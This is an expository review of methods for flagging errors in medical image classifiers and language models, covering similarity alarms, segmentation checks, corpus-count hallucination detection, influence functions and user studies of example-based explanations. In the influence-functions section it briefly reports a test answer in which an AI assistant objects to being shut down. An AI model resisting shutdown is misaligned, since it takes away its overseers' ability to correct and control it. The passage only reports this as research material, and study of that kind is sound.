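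*CANDOR* also tests whether an encoder's measure of similarity reflects disease. For each patient with a finding, the researchers took the five most similar X-rays with the finding and the five most similar without it, drawn from equally large sets taken under the same conditions. They then counted how often the X-rays without the finding were more similar on average. This would happen for half of the patients if similarity were unrelated to disease. It happened for 28% with RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays, 43% with DINOv2, and 46% with an untrained network. DINOv2's success with photos is therefore a poor reason to trust the chest X-rays it selects as similar, and the hospital would do better with an encoder trained on medical images.

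On average, the classifiers missed 30% of the patients in these bad neighbourhoods, where the closest matches lacked the finding, and 17% of the others. But an alarm can't sort patients this way, because doing so requires the correct diagnosis. When the researchers used the predicted label instead, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.65, compared with 0.79 for confidence on the same images. Adding a second encoder may not help much, because the patients with bad neighbourhoods overlapped more than expected by chance for 655 of 660 pairs of encoders.

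### Errors in outlining organs and tumours

Many medical programs do segmentation, which means marking every pixel that belongs to an organ or a tumour. A doctor might use the result to plan radiotherapy, so it matters how good the outline is and not just whether it is right or wrong. The usual measure is the Dice score of two outlines $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

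If one outline covers 100 pixels, the other covers 80, and they share 72, the Dice score is 144/180 = 0.8, compared with 1 for identical outlines.

In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) tested warnings on scans of brains, hearts, prostates, kidneys and lungs. The best method throughout was to have five networks outline the same scan, average the Dice scores for the ten pairs of outlines, and give a warning when the average was low. On the kidney and lung scans, the accepted outlines had an average Dice score more than 0.1 higher than with a basic confidence score from one network, although part of this gain came from the ensemble drawing better outlines.

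The Mahalanobis distance gave the same mixed results here as in classification. It ranked first on most datasets for recognizing foreign scans, but wasn't among the best at recognizing bad outlines. One reason is that many of the kidney scans were hard to outline even though they all came from the same source as the training data, so there was nothing foreign to detect. In the other datasets, the networks outlined some of the foreign scans well.

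Ensembles may work better here than in Bernhardt and colleagues' comparison because drawing an outline involves thousands of small decisions. Five networks can agree that a scan shows a tumour and still disagree visibly about its edges. But they can also make the same mistake, as on one kidney scan where they all marked tissue beyond the kidneys that wasn't part of the target, and there was no warning.

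*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) proposes measuring distance on the predicted outline too. One of its two scores compares the outline's shape with the shapes in a set of reference cases, and the other uses embeddings from DINO-type encoders. Checking the outline is sensible because an impossible kidney shape is more direct evidence of failure than unusual contrast in a scan. The method keeps only the average and spread of the reference cases, so the hospital doesn't have to store patients' scans, but there are also no examples to show a doctor who asks why the alarm went off.

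### Combining the two kinds of score

If distance detects images unlike the training data and confidence detects errors, a hospital might want to use both. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) first rejected images with a large Mahalanobis distance, then rejected low-confidence predictions among the rest. The remaining predictions were more accurate, and fewer of them were for images containing a ruler or annotation. Using distance alone had sometimes lowered accuracy because it rejected good predictions. Using both filters meant rejecting more images, all of which somebody has to read.

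Merging confidence and distance into one score is riskier. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tried this on everyday photos in ten classes, where confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923 and distance with 0.822. The merged score's AUROC fell between the two, so adding distance made the alarm worse than confidence alone. Distance was more useful to Shin and Kim, who changed what it measures. They discard the main directions in which the embeddings vary, search for neighbours within the predicted class using only the remaining directions, and tune how much weight the resulting distance gets alongside confidence. ViM also uses directions in which the training data barely vary, which may be why it did better than most scores on the surgical videos.

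## Language models and the text they were trained on

Suppose the hospital also gives its doctors a language model, a program trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. It is hard to say which questions are out-of-distribution for such a model. Almost none are if we judge by topic, because the web has something on nearly everything, but almost all are if we judge by wording. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, looked up the questions of NQ-Open, a standard test of general knowledge, in a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens and found that 21% of the questions' four-token sequences and 44% of their five-token sequences never occur there.

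It helps to separate three cases:

- An unfamiliar topic, such as a drug approved after the developer collected the training text.
- A rare fact, such as a side effect that appears in only three case reports.
- A familiar topic that needs unfamiliar reasoning, such as the dose of a common drug for a patient who has failing kidneys, takes two other drugs and missed yesterday's dose.

The first two can be detected in the training text because it contains little or nothing relevant. The third can't, because the drug's standard dose appears next to its name in thousands of passages, and the model may repeat it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this kind of error, in which the model follows a pairing that is frequent in the training text instead of the evidence in the prompt. A missing passage also doesn't prove that the model can't work out the dose. *Procedural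 Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes reasoning to procedures in the training text, so the model may have learned the method from calculations about other drugs.

### Looking up the training text

Corpus lookup counts how often the words of a question or answer occur in the training text, instead of measuring the distance to the nearest example. A low count triggers a warning that the model may be outside its competence.

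Reading through a trillion tokens for every question would take far too long, so programs build a suffix array in advance. A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text, and the array lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For "the cat sat on the mat", it looks like this:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Every occurrence of "the" is now in one block, so a program only has to find where the block starts and ends. It can do this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for 1.3 trillion tokens. The search engine *Infini-gram* (2024) works at this scale, and several of the systems below use it.

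### Coverage and log-probability

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such counts help to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. They used RedPajama-INCITE, a pair of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters whose developers had released the training text. The baseline was the average log-probability of the answer:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

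Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. This is roughly the language-model version of softmax confidence, and it is high when the model gave each token of its answer a high probability.

The models answered TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions from memory, and CoQA questions from a passage in the prompt. In the main test, the researchers labeled an answer as hallucinated unless it exactly matched a reference answer, so they presumably mislabeled some correct paraphrases. They counted occurrences of short token sequences from the question and the answer, key phrases from the question, and the whole answer.

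On their own, the counts were weak signals of hallucination. For the two sets of questions answered from memory, the question's counts had an AUROC of about 0.6, and for CoQA they had no measurable value. Log-probability was a better signal throughout. High counts in the answer weren't reliable evidence that it was right, because very frequent answers were often hallucinated. The main exception was CoQA, where a high count for the whole answer was a strong sign that it was right.

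The researchers also trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones, on equal numbers of each. The table gives the best accuracy in their main comparison for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Log-probability of the answer | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 73.3% |

The gain on NQ-Open looks impressive, but I'd-be-careful caveats apply to it.

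The test sets seem to have had only about 33 questions each, and accuracy varied a lot from run to run. The larger set of signals also included the log-probability of the question, so the gains may not come entirely from the counts. Some of the detected errors were formatting faults, in which the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer. These are easy to isolate because that string always has the same count. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

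### Names that never occur together

Counting names instead of word sequences is a more targeted approach. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use such counts to decide when a language model should search Wikipedia:

1. Before the model answers, look up the names in the question. If their average count in the training text is below 1,000, search first and add the results to the prompt.
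2. After each sentence of the answer, extract its claims as triplets $(h, r, t)$, where $r$ is the relation between the names $h$ and $t$.
3. Count the passages of about 1,000 tokens that contain both $h$ and $t$. If the count is zero for any claim, search for $h$ and $r$, then write the sentence again.

In one case, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title was rare enough to trigger a search, which supplied the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then gave his mother's name incorrectly as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occur together in the training text, so the system searched again and found the right answer.

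The researchers compared this with methods that use the model's uncertainty to decide when to search. They used OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, and two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| When the system searches | 7B model, 2Wiki | 7B model, HotpotQA | 32B model, 2Wiki | 32B model, HotpotQA |
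|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.1 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 22.0 |
| Once, at the start | 23.7 | 29.7 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| Low token probability (FLARE) | 22.9 | 20.3 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Entropy and attention (DRAGIN) | 22.8 | 17.5 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Changes in entropy (ETC) | 23.4 | 25.1 | 36.0 | 30.8 |
| Corpus counts (QuCo-RAG) | 32.7 | 35.3 | 46.8 | 41.6 |

Corpus counts clearly give better results, but the comparison is between whole systems, not just their warnings. With the 7B model on 2Wiki, QuCo-RAG searched 2.6 times per question, compared with 1.0 for FLARE and 1.3 for DRAGIN. The systems also search for different things. In the film example, DRAGIN's query included a director the model had made up. Searching more often isn't enough by itself, since a system that searched after every sentence scored only 21.1% on the same questions.

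QuCo-RAG's advantage was large for rare names. When the names in a question occurred one to ten times on average, QuCo-RAG got 28% right, compared with 14% for both FLARE and DRAGIN and 11% without search.

Min and colleagues also tested the warning on questions the system had answered wrongly. The check for names that never occur together caught 52% of the hallucinated sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2Wiki. In most of the cases it missed, both names occurred together but the relation between them was wrong. Searching for the whole claim as an exact phrase raised the detection rates to 81% and 77%, but required 39% to 51% more searches. Because the sample contained only wrong answers, it doesn't show how often either check flags a true sentence.

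False alarms could be common, because a model can get a fact right without having seen the two names together. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and found about 660 facts it had learned. They then removed the sentences that contained both names of each fact, along with many that contained only one, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still got about 400 of the facts right. It was choosing from a list of candidates, so it may have guessed some from related facts, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Even so, failing to find the two names together in the training text is weaker evidence of a hallucination than it seems.

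### A false answer with high coverage

Here are three possible answers to "Which city hosted the 1908 Olympics?", with invented counts. Many passages about the Games mention Rome because it was due to host them but withdrew.

| Answer | True? | Passages with both names | Passages with the exact sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| London hosted the 1908 Olympics | Yes | 5,000 | 40 |
| Rome hosted the 1908 Olympics | No | 900 | 0 |
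| The British capital staged the Games of the IV Olympiad | Yes | 0 | 0 |

A rule that flags answers whose names never appear together in the training text accepts the false answer about Rome and flags the true paraphrase. A rule that requires the exact sentence to appear flags both. But a single page containing "it is a myth that Rome hosted the 1908 Olympics" would make the second rule accept the false answer.

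Averaging the counts of short sequences doesn't help much, because the answers about London and Rome share three of their four two-word sequences, and the very common "hosted the" dominates both averages.

Replacing each name with a standard form would fix some of these errors. An embedding search might also match the paraphrase to passages about London, but it would probably place the sentence about Rome close to them too.

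### Showing the matching passages

A doctor who could read the passages about Rome would see at once that they don't support the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a display of this kind for OLMo models. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those whose words are jointly the least common, up to one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
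3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score that gives rare words more weight, and colour them by relevance.

The search took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer on 98 conversations. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. These ratings measure whether the documents are on topic, not whether they help anyone notice a false answer.

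Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The number of highlights is also a poor warning sign, because it depends partly on the length of the answer, and a false answer made of common phrases can have many.

Rewording also defeats this search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets.

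### Semantic entropy

Paraphrases also cause trouble for log-probability. If a model could word the same answer in several ways, each wording gets only part of the probability, and the model looks less certain than it is. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model.
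3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose ten answers to the Olympics question are "London" four times, "It was London" three times, "the British capital" twice and "Rome" once. Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives nine for London and one for Rome, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

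*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes uncertainty about tokens from uncertainty about meaning. Neither measure detects an error that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers are "Rome", the semantic entropy is zero, just as an ensemble gives no warning when all its networks misread the collapsed lung.

Semantic entropy and corpus counts should therefore complement each other. Semantic entropy handles paraphrases, and a corpus count of zero can reveal a fabrication that the model repeats every time. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Min and colleagues included semantic entropy in their comparisons, so their results don't show how much corpus counts would add to it.

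### Classifiers built on language-model embeddings

Language models can classify text as well as write answers. A hospital might use one to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and the classifier would have a limited set of labelled examples. The neighbour methods from earlier sections then apply with little change.

In *Interpretable by Design*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) call their method a wrapper box. They train a language model on the task as usual, then give the embeddings from its second-to-last layer to a simpler classifier that makes the final prediction. For the classifier, they tried a vote among the nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a method based on clusters. Accuracy was mostly similar to that of the original models when they tested three language models on detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

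The examples faithfully explain the wrapper's prediction because they determine it, but the original model may give a different prediction. Showing only some of the examples can also mislead. For example, if a message's five nearest neighbours are, in order, routine, routine, urgent, urgent and urgent, the wrapper predicts "urgent", but a screen with room for two examples shows two routine messages. Su and colleagues suggest choosing examples that match the prediction instead. This makes the display consistent but hides the disagreement among the neighbours that might have warned the user.

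The neighbour version has an advantage in flagging unfamiliar messages because it already calculates distances to the examples, while a decision tree assigns every message to a group, however strange the message is. In all three versions, the reference set contains only the task examples, not the web text that the language model learned from first. So a message about a rare disease could be far from every example even though the model has seen plenty of text about that disease.

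### Influence functions on large models

Influence functions could in principle cover the web text too, by estimating how much each passage contributed to an answer. The obstacle is again the size of the Hessian. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the Hessian layer by layer, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

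In larger models, the most influential training passages resembled the model's answer in more abstract ways. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship says goodbye to its computer.

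Influence was spread over many passages, so a short list of them leaves out most of what shaped an answer. A passage had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Counts of names that occur together ignore this order, so they may overstate how well the training text supports an answer.

The researchers could search only a fraction of the training text, and they didn't retrain the models to check the estimates. Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, then tried to identify the examples that had led to a harmful answer. When 8% of the examples were harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 7% of cases for one model and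 21% for the other. Comparing embeddings ranked a harmful example first in 96% to 98% of cases.

However, this test favours embeddings because it assumes that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the answer. Koh and Liang showed with handwritten digits that the training examples most similar to a test case are not always the most influential. Li and colleagues also blame approximation errors, incomplete training and the definition of influence itself, which measures changes in parameters that may not change the model's behaviour.

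Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test, using facts that a model learned only when the relevant sentences were in its training data. Even then, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both names in the fact. For one method on Wikipedia, 19% contained both names and 66% contained only one. A doctor who sees no passage that states the answer therefore can't conclude that the answer is unsupported. Influence functions did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars".

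Keyword search is often better than influence methods at finding passages that state a given fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that BM25, a keyword search method, beat its best influence method at this task for a model with 8 billion parameters. As models improved, however, the most influential passages became more likely to state the fact.

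Low influence is also ambiguous. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions may miss redundancy, where only removing a whole group of sentences has a measurable effect. If thousands of pages give the standard dose of a drug, removing any one page changes almost nothing. Each page's influence could then be as low as if the training text had nothing to do with the answer.

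### When the training data are secret

Most of these methods need the training text, which the developers of many leading models don't release. Without it, an outsider can't count how often a fact occurs, retrieve the passages behind an answer or calculate their influence. Su and colleagues note that private training data rule out example-based explanations.

A public corpus can substitute for a model's own training text. Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 training text to decide when other developers' models should search. On 2Wiki, this raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 50% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 50% to 60% for GPT-5-chat. They argue that the method works because large web corpora overlap.

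These results show that the public corpus is useful for deciding when to search, but not that its counts match those in the secret training data. A fact missing from the public corpus might be in a textbook the developer licensed, and a fact common there might be on pages the developer filtered out. Also, if the public corpus is older than the model, every recent drug looks unfamiliar, including those in the model's training data.

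OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a developer could run the search itself and report the counts without publishing the text. Users would have to trust those counts.

Uncertainty estimates depend less on the developer's openness, but they aren't always available. Min and colleagues couldn't run FLARE on GPT-5-chat because the service limits access to the model's probabilities. A second model can supply the missing probabilities, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* points out that these reflect the second model's uncertainty about the text. Semantic entropy needs only repeated answers to the same question, so a hospital could calculate it without seeing the training data or the probabilities.

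## What people notice when they are shown examples

Showing people examples works only if they notice that something is wrong and reject the prediction. The most important results of an experiment with participants are therefore the share of wrong predictions they reject and the share of right predictions they accept.

Many experiments measure trust in the model, satisfaction with the explanation or the average accuracy of people's decisions. These are poor substitutes for measuring whether people notice the model's errors. Trust can rise for right and wrong predictions alike, and average accuracy depends heavily on how often the model is right. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a radiologist who accepts every prediction is 95% accurate but catches none of the classifier's errors.

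A person's decisions to accept or reject predictions can be scored by AUROC, just as an alarm can. Each decision is a score with only two values, so if ties count as half, the AUROC for spotting wrong predictions is the average of the share of wrong predictions rejected and the share of right predictions accepted. A radiologist who rejects 60% of wrong predictions and accepts 80% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.7. One who rejects everything, or rejects at random, has an AUROC of 0.5.

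### Three neighbours or a heatmap

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants photos with an ImageNet classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw either a heatmap highlighting parts of the photo or the three training photos from the predicted class whose embeddings were closest to the new photo's. About half of the participants judged everyday ImageNet photos, and the rest judged photos of dog breeds. The table gives percentages for unaltered photos.

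| What participants saw | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 86 | 61 | 75 | 42 |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 89 | 59 | 78 | 39 |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 87 | 60 | 79 | 32 |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 84 | 60 | 71 | 46 |
| Three neighbours | 89 | 63 | 80 | 33 |

On everyday photos, seeing the neighbours helped people slightly in judging both right and wrong labels. On photos of dogs, the neighbours made people more willing to accept any label, and people who saw them caught fewer errors than people who saw only the model's confidence.

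On everyday photos, neighbours helped mostly when the classifier was already unsure. Participants shown neighbours rejected 89% of wrong labels with confidence below 30%, compared with 79% for participants shown only the confidence. For wrong labels with confidence of at least 80%, the figures were 45% and 43%. The small gain at high confidence is disappointing because a confidence threshold would let those errors through.

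The dog photos also show that average accuracy can mislead. Half of the unaltered photos had wrong labels, but the classifier labels most ordinary dog photos correctly, so the researchers also estimated how accurate people's decisions would be on the ordinary mix. Showing neighbours gave the highest estimate, 83%, compared with 81% for a confidence threshold with no person involved. The main reason is that people shown neighbours accepted 97% of the correct high-confidence labels, while people shown only the confidence accepted 87%. However, neighbours were the second-worst of the five displays for catching errors.

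Everyone in the experiment, including the confidence-only group, saw a short definition and three random photos of the predicted class before each question. The comparison is therefore closer to nearest examples against random examples than to examples against none. The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts, whose average accuracy was 77% with neighbours and 68% with GradCAM. The gap is sizeable, but it is weak evidence because one group had only six people and the other five. No experts saw the confidence alone.

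### How an error comes to look supported

The neighbours in this experiment all came from the predicted class. Papernot and McDaniel chose neighbours the same way to explain the "basketball" label, and Su and colleagues suggested choosing examples that match the prediction. This leaves out neighbours from other classes, which are the evidence against the label, although it seems a natural way to explain one.

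Suppose the hospital's classifier misreads a faint effusion as an opacity. Here are the six nearest training scans, with invented distances:

| Rank | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Effusion |
| 2 | 0.42 | Effusion |
| 3 | 0.45 | Opacity |
| 4 | 0.46 | Effusion |
| 5 | 0.47 | Opacity |
| 6 | 0.50 | Opacity |

A plain search for three neighbours returns two effusions and an opacity, which might make the radiologist hesitate. A search restricted to the predicted class returns the scans ranked 3, 5 and 6. These are all opacities that look like the new scan, and the radiologist can't see that the effusions look even more like it. The Trust Score would be 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, so an alarm set to go off below 1 would have caught the error.

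The restricted search will often find convincing matches for wrong predictions, because classifiers tend to confuse things that look alike. A large class also gives the search more chances to find a lookalike. So a close match within the predicted class is only weak evidence for the prediction, unless it is closer than the best match in any other class.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) found the same problem with birds, which, like dog breeds, most lay people know little about. The experiments had 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of display and dataset. One display showed up to five neighbours from the predicted class. Another, called CHM-Corr, re-ranked the 50 nearest images by comparing small patches, then drew boxes around the patches that matched best.

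| Display (birds) | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 90% | 41% | 0.66 |
| Neighbours from the predicted class | 96% | 33% | 0.65 |
| Examples with matching patches marked | 86% | 53% | 0.70 |

(The 96% follows from the group's average accuracy, since half of the predictions were right.)

The plain neighbours mainly made people less suspicious and barely changed how well they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. People in the neighbour group accepted two-thirds of the errors, even though they also saw how many of the 20 nearest images had the predicted label.

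When the researchers showed the same examples without the boxes marking patches, average accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, so the boxes account for most of the benefit. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that some boxes landed on background, which gave people a visible reason to doubt the match. The groups aren't fully comparable, because each judged a different classifier and therefore different photos and errors. This may also explain why people shown no examples had the highest average accuracy on ImageNet (82%, against 76% with plain neighbours).

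The researchers also estimated the accuracy of a simple combination of an alarm and a display, in which the system accepts confident predictions automatically and sends people only the rest. On birds, the final decisions were 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the classifier alone when people saw plain neighbours, and 0.8 points more accurate when they saw the marked patches.

### Showing the alternatives

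If the problem is that the display leaves out the competing classes, adding them may help. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PCNN*, using bird photos and 60 lay participants. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted class. The other saw one neighbour from each of the five classes the classifier ranked as most probable, so a photo labelled "Caspian tern" might appear beside several kinds of tern.

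When participants saw neighbours from the predicted class, they rejected 22% of the wrong labels and accepted 91% of the right ones. When they saw neighbours from five classes, they rejected 49% and accepted 80%. The neighbours from five classes made participants more suspicious, but also better at telling right labels from wrong ones, although they were still not very good at it (the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.65).

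(*PCNN* also cites an earlier experiment in which people supposedly accepted 81.5% of wrong predictions. That figure, from Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's neighbour group, covers all predictions. For wrong ones it was 67%.)

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. The classifier was right on 88.6% of the test photos, so 1,000 photos would include about 886 right labels and 114 wrong ones. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, the two displays would give these results:

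| Per 1,000 photos | Predicted class only | Five probable classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 25 | 56 |
| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Correct decisions overall | 83% | 76% |

The display that helps people catch more errors would make their decisions less accurate overall, because it adds about three false alarms for each extra error caught. A hospital might gladly accept that to avoid missing a collapsed lung, but probably not to sort a waiting list. People might also reject fewer predictions once they noticed that most predictions were right.

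This remedy works best when the right answer is among the alternatives. For the collapsed lung, the hospital's two-label classifier could offer only an opacity and an effusion. The radiologist would have to realize that neither is a good match, which is a different task from choosing the better one.

### Neighbours can change how people see the input

People catch a model's errors by comparing its answer with their own, and seeing neighbours can also affect that comparison. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 online participants predicted whether a classifier would label each photo as baseball. After each prediction, they saw the classifier's answer. In the second and third rounds, one group also saw the photo's four nearest neighbours, regardless of class. The researchers had chosen photos whose neighbours often came from the other class.

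In the last round, people with neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 for people without them. But the classifier was right on 14 photos in each round, so someone who assumed it was always right would have done almost as well as the people with neighbours. People evidently treated each neighbour as a vote for its class, since they gained most on photos whose neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and did worse than people without neighbours when few of them did.

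Participants also judged for themselves whether each photo was about baseball. This was easy, and in the first round the group that would later see neighbours got 98.9% right. Once the neighbours appeared, that group's accuracy fell to 92.4% and then rose slightly to 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photo, 56% of the people shown neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of those who weren't.

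A radiologist's own reading is often the only independent check on a classifier. If looking at four similar X-rays with effusions leads the radiologist to see an effusion too, that check is weaker. Asking the radiologist to record a diagnosis before seeing the examples would presumably help, though Glasgow and colleagues didn't test this.

### Hidden defects in a model

A defect in a model can also affect many predictions at once, as when an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such a defect to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

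The researchers created the defects themselves by planting spurious signals in three sets of training images: hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared in only one class. For example, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class might carry the tag.

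To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to the signal's class, they called it spurious. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

They then used influence functions to rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, computing the rankings on a simpler model that imitated the network to make this practical. For each test image, they measured what share of the top-ranked training images came from its true class. This share differed between normal and spurious models when the test images contained the signal, but a statistical test found no difference when they didn't. An engineer who checked the model only on hand X-rays without a tag would therefore see no sign of a problem.

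Even a tagged X-ray could mislead the engineer. With a spurious model, more of the top-ranked images contained the signal. Because these images all came from one class, the ranking could look more consistent than a normal model's, which the researchers warn could create "illusory confidence". The engineer would have to notice that the top-ranked X-rays share a tag as well as a diagnosis, and a slight blur would be much harder to spot than a tag.

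The study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers by how likely they would be to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some got a hint that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no hint | Spurious model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Spurious model, hint |
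|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Influential images left people as hesitant about the normal model as about the spurious ones. Both kinds got a median rating of 3, with or without the hint. If the test had included only spurious models, the images might have looked helpful, because people who saw just the predictions rated those models 4. A median on a five-point scale can hide small differences, but an engineer needs a clear difference to decide whether to deploy a model.

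Only TCAV with a hint led people to reject the spurious model. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has named in advance, such as a hospital tag, so it is mainly useful for confirming a suspicion.

These results are weak evidence of how people respond to unfamiliar inputs, because the examples match an unfamiliar scan poorly, whereas with a hidden shortcut they match well for the wrong reason. A new scan with the tag lies close to the tagged training scans, so neither its distance from them nor its similarity to the prototypes gives any warning. The experiment shows that people tend to overlook a suspiciously good match, but they might still notice a poor one.

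### What happens with clinicians

Doctors know far more about medical images than most people know about terns, so they might get more out of examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Eleven used example-based explanations, broadly defined to include counterfactual images, which are altered versions of the patient's own scan. A counterfactual image can show what the prediction depends on, but it isn't a known case and doesn't show how close the scan is to the training data.

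The review found that explanations improved clinicians' trust or confidence much more often than they improved safety. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an improvement. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

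Both positive results came from displays designed to make clinicians stop and compare. One study, with 10 clinicians, presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Like the five-class display for birds, it put the alternatives in front of people. The other study, with 16 clinicians, showed similar cases, and average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. That two-point gain could come from clinicians catching more errors, rejecting fewer correct predictions, or both.

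The mixed result came from a study in which six clinicians saw prototypes and scores for image features. These explanations made the clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. According to the review, the clinicians became more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong, much like lay people who were shown neighbours from the predicted class.

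Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based methods had the most consistently positive results of any explanation type. That fairly summarizes everything the studies measured, but the evidence on catching errors is thin. The example-based study they rated strongest had 118 participants and found that counterfactual images did more for trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heatmap. Its participants weren't experts, and neither outcome shows whether they would have caught a wrong prediction. Across all explanation types, only eight studies had a low risk of bias.

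*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gains in an experiment on skin lesions. One dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 photos without help. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same photos again, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six most similar labelled photos beside each one. The similar photos could have any of seven diagnoses, and the doctors saw no separate classifier prediction.

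The readers' average accuracy rose from 62% to 85%. They corrected 224 of about 340 wrong diagnoses and changed only 20 of about 560 right ones to a wrong answer. They missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.4 to 4.0 for right diagnoses but only from 2.7 to 2.9 for wrong ones.

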